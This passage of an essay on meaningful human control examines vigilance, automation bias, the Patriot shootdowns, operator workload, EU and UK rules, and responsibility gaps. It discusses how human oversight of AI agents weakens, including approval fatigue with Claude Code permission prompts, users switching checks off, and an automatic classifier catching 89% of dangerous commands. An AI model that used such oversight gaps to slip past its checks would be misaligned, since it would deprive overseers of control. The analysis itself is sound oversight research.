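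The chapter also discusses artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions using a computational model of morality. It describes the technology as immature, but suggests that a machine's decisions might count as indirectly human-controlled if all the values in its model came from people. It also suggests that this may be the only feasible kind of prior control for very capable machines in complex settings. Allowing such machines would be a large exception to the rule that machines make no moral decisions.

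### Is teaming still out of reach?

In their 2024 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues said that the most advanced AI was only beginning to show elementary team behaviour. They acknowledged some progress with large language models but considered it insufficient for human-level teaming. Their judgment of AI's abilities is now outdated. The software agents of 2026 plan long tasks, divide them among themselves, ask questions and report in ordinary language, and a person can redirect them halfway through. Robots that must do the same in a dark building also face problems with sensing and movement, so the judgment may hold longer for the house search than for office work.

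Their other requirement, justified trust, does not follow from ability. People come to trust a colleague over months of shared work, and according to the paper, trust in machines will grow just as gradually. But a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and experience with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Fluent conversation makes this worse by encouraging trust before anyone has evidence for it.

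Militaries began using human-machine teams before this question was settled. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone considered a particular target. But it indicates that people and AI already share lethal work at a pace that leaves little time for trust to develop gradually. People and AI can work as a team in 2026, but there is not yet enough evidence to justify trusting this arrangement as a form of meaningful control over dangerous tasks.

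### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known official rule on dividing decisions between people and weapons, sets a looser standard than any of these designs. First issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The 2023 text says "will be designed" where van Diggelen and colleagues quote "shall be designed", but the duty seems to be the same.

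The US government deliberately chose the word "judgment", which covers broad human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require anyone to control it by hand. The government has also explained that the "appropriate" level of judgment can vary between weapons and between the functions of one weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it permits such weapons if they pass the required reviews. It therefore allows prior control and, in principle, goal-based control.

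The directive does not require a human operator to be "in the loop" in the strict sense, although an official told NOTUS that it maintains that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official's statement is correct only if switching the weapon on counts as approving everything that follows. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. By the standard of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, that is fair only as far as those people have the ability and authority to match that responsibility.

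Some of the directive's other provisions help provide that ability. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and their training must cover what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or ask for further input. This last requirement is close to what prior control needs, because it limits how far ahead anyone has to predict and sets out what the machine does when the prediction fails.

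The directive does not cover the whole design problem. It excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities, so it does not apply to the acoustic mine that makes it so hard to say who decides, or to an unarmed surveillance drone that invades people's privacy. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons and thought it left the 2012 policy largely intact. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks a more basic difficulty is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

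A newer text may by now have replaced the 2023 directive. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The yearly review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Obedience to commanders is a narrower aim than responsiveness to moral reasons, since a weapon can follow an order exactly even if the person who gave it has misjudged the situation. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for AI-planned attacks, but it does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS.

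## Giving the operator enough time, information and authority

Suppose the delivery company follows all the advice so far. It fits rear cameras, makes the vehicles wait for an answer before they enter a cycle lane, and gives the operator written authority to make the final decision. Her job may still be impossible. By four o'clock she has approved sixty harmless proposals in a row, and she hasn't driven through the city herself for a year. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe the same problem in automated cars, where the manufacturer and the law may expect a driver to take over faster than any driver can.

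### Fading vigilance

People are poor at watching for rare events. Watching takes effort, and the longer nothing happens, the less they expect something to happen. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s while investigating why airborne radar operators failed to notice submarines. His volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

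A recent experiment found a similar decline among people supervising a software agent. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

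The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with its own automatic check. These objections apply more to the overall figure than to the decline, since the testers worked under the same conditions throughout. But people who click quickly may be more likely to reach fifty prompts, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

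### Losing track of the situation

A driver learns the vehicle's speed, the state of the road and the habits of other drivers while driving, but someone supervising an automated vehicle learns them only if she looks for them. When the machine hands back control, she first has to find out what is going on.

Calvert and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between two and 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car. The 26 drivers were in a simulator at motorway speed, were sometimes reading, and faced no danger. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds and about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

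Zhang and colleagues, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when using a handheld device. Designers should not rely on the average, because it is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and because a driver can have her hands on the wheel before she understands what is wrong. Most of this research used simulators, so the exact figures may not hold for the cars of 2026. A remote operator is probably slower than a driver, since she may not have been looking at the street before the alert.

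The same difficulty occurs on ships. Dynamic positioning automatically holds a vessel in place, and its operators described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", according to Calvert and colleagues. When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the displays did not show the overall situation at a glance.

Some operators never have an accurate understanding of the automation they work with. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, faulty sensor readings triggered a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand, and the pilots in the first crash did not know it existed.

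### Losing the skill

Automation takes away the practice an operator needs to take over, and then leaves her the unusually hard cases. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and some clinical evidence now supports it.

Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill was real, it took only months and affected experienced specialists.

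The delivery operator needs to judge gaps in traffic. She may have been good at this on her first day and much worse by the day of the accident, and the company would not know unless it had tested her in between.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. People sensibly check a machine less when it is right 99 times in 100, because nearly every check turns out to be unnecessary. This habit leads to automation bias, and it can make a more accurate machine harder to supervise.

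In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced readers fell from 82% to about 45%. A real clinic would soon stop using a system that made so many mistakes, and radiologists would have even less reason to check a more accurate one.

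### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them, either automatically or with an operator's approval.

On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification request and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

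The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, judged that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of what was in the air. Their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

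On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to ready status without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Crews in Iraq needed to be much more suspicious of a missile report than this training had made them, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraqi forces fired nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots defended. The automatic procedure and the training would have made sense under heavy missile attack, when a few seconds' doubt could lead to many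 deaths.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop and had the authority to hold fire, but it lacked time and information, and had not been prepared to doubt what the screen showed. Each of these problems had a cause outside the control van, in the training syllabus, a delayed shipment or the classification software.

### Alarm fatigue and approval fatigue

People who hear many false alarms learn to ignore alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 77 intensive-care beds, too many for nurses to respond to each one and still do their other work. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they examined, they judged 89% to be false.

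Permission prompts for software agents have a similar effect. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier company figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

A high approval rate for commands does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Their 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans is more informative, because it suggests that they read the plans. Plans are infrequent, cover a lot of work and are written for people to read, while single commands are frequent and often cryptic. Not every rejection means that the user found an error, since some users may just prefer another approach.

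Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. These users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which may be a reasonable way to supervise work they can easily undo.

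In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. In the experiment with the paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the sessions.

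If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the cases that the check could not settle, after a long stretch with little reason to watch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Given the figures on plans, the delivery company could have its operator make one decision for a whole street instead of one for every parked van. At the start of the afternoon, the software could show her the street, and she would decide whether the vehicles may use its cycle lane at all before six o'clock. She would have fewer decisions to make, and each would be worth thinking about.

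### Duty without authority

An operator may be alert, informed and skilled and still have no power to change the outcome. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells how the researcher Antonio Aloisi was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. Staff were at the gate to help, but the only two free seats went to the first two people on the list, whatever the other passengers' circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop had become a mere spokesperson for the algorithm.

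Content moderators can be in the same position. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticizes companies for expecting human reviewers to take responsibility for decisions while giving them strict instructions on how to code each case. It argues that the executives and technologists who design the review process should bear the burden instead.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that an override provides little assurance if the organisation discourages its use or if there is no time to use it. The delivery company's hourly target for clearing alerts could discourage rejections. A simple check for such discouragement is to look at what happened to the last few operators who often said no.

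### An invented workload example

In a hypothetical example, one operator supervises twelve vehicles, each of which raises three alerts an hour, and an alert takes 1.5 minutes to handle on average. That makes 36 alerts and 54 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is busy 90% of the time. Because alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, a queue forms, and the remaining six minutes an hour is very little time to clear it.

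For a simple queue with random arrivals and random handling times, the average wait before the operator turns to an alert is

W = ρ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of alerts arriving per hour, μ is the number she could handle per hour without a pause, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time she is busy. With twelve vehicles, λ is 36 and μ is 40, so W is 0.9/4 of an hour, or 13.5 minutes. With six vehicles, λ is 18 and W is 0.45/22 of an hour, or about 1.2 minutes. Halving the number of vehicles makes the wait eleven times shorter.

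| Arrangement | Time each operator is busy | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 10 seconds | Alerts waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 6 vehicles | 45% | 1.2 minutes | 42% | 7% |
| One operator, 8 vehicles | 60% | 2.3 minutes | 57% | 16% |
| One operator, 12 vehicles | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 89% | 64% |
| Two operators sharing 12 vehicles | 45% | 0.4 minutes | 25% | under 1% |

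The operator in the cycle-lane accident was supervising eight vehicles, and two alerts were waiting while she dealt with a third. In this model, an operator with eight vehicles has three or more alerts to deal with about a fifth of the time, so her workload that afternoon was not unusual.

Whether a wait matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose a vehicle starts to pull out by itself while a cyclist is 20 metres behind it, riding at five metres a second. The operator has four seconds to stop it. Average waits of 1.2 and 13.5 minutes are both too long here, and even an operator with no queue could not study the alert in time. If the vehicle instead stays put until she answers, the cyclist is safe however long she takes. Staffing matters most for problems that develop over minutes. If a vehicle has stopped outside a fire station and an engine will need to leave in five minutes,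 an operator with six vehicles will usually get to the alert in time, but one with twelve usually won't.

The model's assumption that alerts arise independently favors the company, because a single event can trigger many at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff a surge of requests to confirm what to do. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog had delayed responses and added to congestion.

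The model also assumes that the operator keeps taking 90 seconds per alert as the queue grows, but real people hurry. If she cuts her average to 60 seconds, the wait with twelve vehicles falls from 13.5 minutes to 1.5. The queue therefore gives her a reason to skim even if no manager tells her to, and skimming makes automation bias more likely.

### What the remedies cost

Giving each operator fewer machines raises wage costs and again makes it hard for operators to stay alert. With two vehicles, the operator in the example would have nine minutes of work an hour. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had only one car to watch.

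A second operator can share the queue or check the first operator's decisions. In the model, when two operators each take the next alert from a common queue for twelve vehicles, the average wait is 23 seconds, compared with 1.2 minutes when each handles six vehicles separately. However, operators who share a queue don't know any one vehicle's recent history as well.

Checking has a poorer record. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

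A checker adds little if her information has the same faults as the operator's. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm enemy movement. Ramos, who led the platoon, authorised fire that wounded two American Rangers. No AI was involved. The reports agreed because everyone was expecting the enemy, and two operators looking at the same camera image can just as easily agree because they share an expectation. A second delivery operator would be more useful with a different view of the street.

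Attention monitoring uses cameras or sensors to warn operators who look away. It reduces their privacy, and cameras can detect where they are looking but not whether they have taken in what is there. Operators can also learn to satisfy the monitoring without staying attentive. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with partial automation for a month. They learned how the attention reminders worked and did other things between them.

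If reading explanations adds 15 seconds to each alert, the operator with twelve vehicles has 63 minutes of work an hour and the queue grows all day. Explanations also do not reliably help people notice errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A short statement of what the machine has not checked, such as "no view behind vehicle", would probably help the delivery operator more than a paragraph on why the cycle lane is the best route.

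The evidence for practice with failures is stronger. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found that people who had met automation failures in training checked the system more thoroughly afterwards, though some still followed wrong advice. The company could mix staged dangerous proposals into the ordinary alerts, much as Anthropic's study did, and tell operators afterwards which ones they had missed. Drills take up working time and must never move a real vehicle. They also prepare people best for failures that the trainers have thought of, and the Patriot crews' training had left out the kind that occurred.

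A safe stop needs no human, so it is the only one of these remedies that can work within four seconds. But the machine has to detect correctly when stopping is safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its safety routine then made it pull over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres, because the software had not detected that she was underneath. A vehicle that stops too readily also causes problems, including blocked streets and more alerts for the operator.

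The delivery company should therefore start with the rear sensor as an independent backup, and test it with people close to and under the vehicle. Two operators could then share twelve vehicles and practise regularly with staged failures. This arrangement leaves the operators the decisions that take minutes, which people can make well. It costs about twice as much in wages as the one-operator desk.

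### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed general rules on these matters. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both.

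The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this requirement counts as disproportionate under the law.

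The list covers information and authority better than time, because it sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum time for a decision. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the automation had missed. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which argued that such policies often rely on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether the human control works. Still, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a court that took that word seriously would have trouble accepting an operator whose alerts wait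 13.5 minutes on average.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

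Even then, Article 14 might not apply to the delivery vehicles. Road vehicles come under separate approval laws. A small pavement robot might count as machinery, which the 2026 regulation took out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

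### The UK Joint Committee's report

Britain has no comparable law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the question for more than a year and took evidence in ten hearings. Its report of 14 September 2026 held that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. As Crick summarises it, a person who reviews an automated decision should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee was writing about decisions on people's rights, but the delivery operator needs the same things.

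The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. It calls for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. The same reasoning applies when a deployer passes the blame to an operator.

The committee called for an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and that everyone in the supply chain would have due diligence duties suited to their role. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports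 that the deadline passed without any commitments.

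## Deciding what each person must foresee before use

After the cyclist's injury, the engineer who allowed cycle lanes, the buyer who accepted vehicles with no rear camera and the manager who assigned eight of them to one operator could each say they had not foreseen the accident. That may be true, but it excuses them only if they had no duty to look for such risks beforehand.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

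Devitt, following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, considers people morally to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it or contributed significantly to it. An action can be faulty because the person intended harm or was reckless or negligent.

People intend a harm when it is their goal or a means to their goal. If the delivery operator recognises the cyclist as a neighbour she hates, and approves the manoeuvre so that the vehicle will hit him, she intends the injury.

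Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk that one is aware of. Suppose a manager has read in a test report that the vehicles cannot detect anything behind them. He knows cyclists use the lanes all afternoon, but he lets the vehicles enter them because deliveries are running late. He is reckless even if he hopes nobody gets hurt. Sending one vehicle with urgently needed blood along an almost empty lane at night might not be reckless, because that risk may be justified.

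Negligence means failing to notice or guard against a risk when a reasonable person in the same position would have done so. An engineer is negligent if she copies the cycle-lane setting from the software of a slow pavement robot and never asks what might come up from behind, because a competent engineer would have thought of that danger.

Devitt instead defines a reckless person as someone who can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as someone who does not consider the probable harmful consequences. The phrase "can foresee" blurs the distinction, because the engineer could have foreseen the harm too. The difference is that only the manager actually had the risk in mind.

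Negligence also depends on how much care is reasonable. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) distinguishes ordinary prudence, which is what people in one's circumstances normally have to do, from maximal prudence, which is everything in one's power, and defines negligence as a failure of ordinary prudence. In Rosen's example, a walker named Ed watches carefully for signs but misses them and strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office, but nobody expects that of a walker. A company that will send hundreds of vehicles down the same lanes for years is in different circumstances, and ordinary prudence for it surely includes the equivalent of looking up the boundary.

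### Matthias's responsibility gap

All three kinds of fault assume that someone meant the harm, saw it coming or should have seen it coming. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that there will often be no such person when the harm comes from a machine that learns. His argument has five steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.
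2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and this gives control to the operator who follows the manual. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer answers for it.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings that nobody controls. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
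4. Supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast for a person or has better information.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control for others to hold them responsible fairly.

In the second step, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias illustrates the third step with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait.

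Matthias connects the problem to how engineers build such systems. Engineers can read and correct the rules of an old-fashioned expert system, but they have to infer the knowledge in a neural network from its behavior because that knowledge is spread over many numerical weights. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, Matthias assumes that learning continues during use, so engineers have to permit the errors the system needs in order to learn. He thinks society cannot give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot handle tasks like traffic control or planetary exploration.

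### How specific must foresight be?

The third step is true of particular actions, but not of kinds of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed this kind of injury might follow. Others, including John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough that he could have expected someone might get hurt.

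Similarly, the cyclist's accident can be described more or less specifically. Nobody could have foreseen that this vehicle would hit this cyclist beside this lorry. The general risk that vehicles sometimes hurt people was foreseeable, but bicycles carry that risk too, and the company could not use it to decide what to change. At a level between these, the engineer could have foreseen that a vehicle with no view behind it will sometimes pull out in front of a cyclist, which suggests adding a rear sensor. A sensible rule is that a person's foresight is specific enough when they could use it to identify which precaution to take.

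By this rule, several of Matthias's examples leave no responsibility gap. The lift manufacturer could foresee that a lift still learning by trial and error would occasionally leave someone waiting far too long, and could have added a rule that sends the nearest lift after five minutes. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and injures a small child at home. Perhaps nobody could predict the gallop, but a toy that experiments with how it walks may well end up moving too fast around children, and a speed limit would deal with any fast gait it found.

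Matthias half accepts this. He says in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but sets that aside as "a different point". It seems to be the main point, since a manufacturer that is responsible for releasing a machine with a known tendency to err is responsible for errors of that kind. In another footnote he rejects statistical prediction because it is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for a risk without such a guarantee. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge is responsible for the risk to drivers, even though they cannot predict which car the bricks will hit.

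Suppose a company's vehicles enter cycle lanes 1,000 times a day, and one entry in 50,000 injures someone. The company can expect about seven injuries a year, and the chance of a year without any is less than one in 1,000. An operator who approves 40 entries a shift for 220 shifts approves 8,800 a year. She has about a five-in-six chance of finishing the year without an injury, so her experience is likely to make her think the manoeuvre is safe. The company could therefore foresee with near certainty a harm that the operator has little chance of noticing. It would be unfair to expect the same foresight of both unless the company shares its figures with her.

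Matthias is more convincing where the makers have already taken every reasonable precaution. He describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return, so some healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis. Matthias does not blame the programmers, and attributes the remaining errors to society's decision to use a risky technology for its benefits. This seems right, but someone can still answer for the errors. The people who chose the technology can explain their decision, and the patients may accept or dispute the explanation.

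Matthias's argument does succeed for new kinds of harm that reasonable testing would not have revealed. Such harms are more likely in machines that keep learning during use or take on open-ended tasks. A company can make them rarer by keeping the software unchanged between updates and testing each new version before release.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a similar argument to oppose autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow considers whom to charge when an AI does it.

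The designers are responsible only if they were negligent, and they may have two defences. First, if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the designers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

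Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that autonomous weapons are comparable to artillery if "autonomous" means only that a weapon is not fully predictable, and he puts existing weapons in this group. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

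The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that others can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way people would find morally compelling. He concludes that advanced weapons will resemble child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so deploying such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

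The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite conclusion. People readily blame a commander who gives a twelve-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, because the commander knows that children lack judgement. Miller (2025) argues more generally that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know or should know is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Miller therefore thinks that there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, although there may still be a legal one.

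Other writers reject Sparrow's conclusion for different reasons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

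The blank check ensures that someone is answerable, but it does not make that person blameworthy. A general who signs for a carefully tested weapon has done nothing wrong if it later does something nobody could have expected. If the general has no power to refuse the deployment, the signature just makes a more senior person the moral crumple zone. The proposal is useful only if the person who signs has seen the test results and can refuse.

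Sparrow raises a further difficulty about people who make the final decision but depend on a machine for their information. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes such a case, in which a pilot attacks a convoy because drones accompanying the aircraft have assessed the vehicles as military targets. An investigation finds that the vehicles were carrying refugees. On Miller's approach, the investigators should ask who knew how often the drones made this mistake. If the test team knew and did not tell the pilot, the test team bears more responsibility. If nobody measured the error rate, Miller's claim depends on saying that someone "should have known", and some philosophers deny that this can justify blame.

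### The case against blaming people for what they did not notice

Suppose the delivery company has now fitted rear cameras. An operator has been at her desk for 90 minutes, and her attention has drifted, as research on vigilance predicts. An alert comes in, and a cyclist's front wheel is just visible at the edge of the rear image. She looks at the screen, does not see the wheel and approves the manoeuvre. She is well rested, bears nobody ill will and does not know she is taking a risk.

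Zimmerman and Rosen would probably excuse her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument, someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. People cannot decide what to believe, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away a manual unread. The same test applies to that earlier conduct, so if she did not realise that throwing away the manual was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not realising. She is therefore to blame for the harm only if her ignorance traces back to something she did while fully aware that it was wrong.

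Zimmerman and Rosen accept that most everyday blame for careless mistakes is unjustified, because few such mistakes begin with someone knowingly doing wrong. On their view, the operator would be to blame if, for example, she had turned down a break while thinking she ought to take it, but not if she never noticed she was tiring.

The argument may also excuse her manager, if the manager never thought about attention. A manager who has read the vigilance research and schedules two-hour stretches at the screen, knowing that this is wrong, is to blame. Rosen also applies the argument to people who know the facts but do not see that they are acting wrongly. His example is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. A manager in an industry where every company schedules two-hour stretches could offer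 much the same defence.

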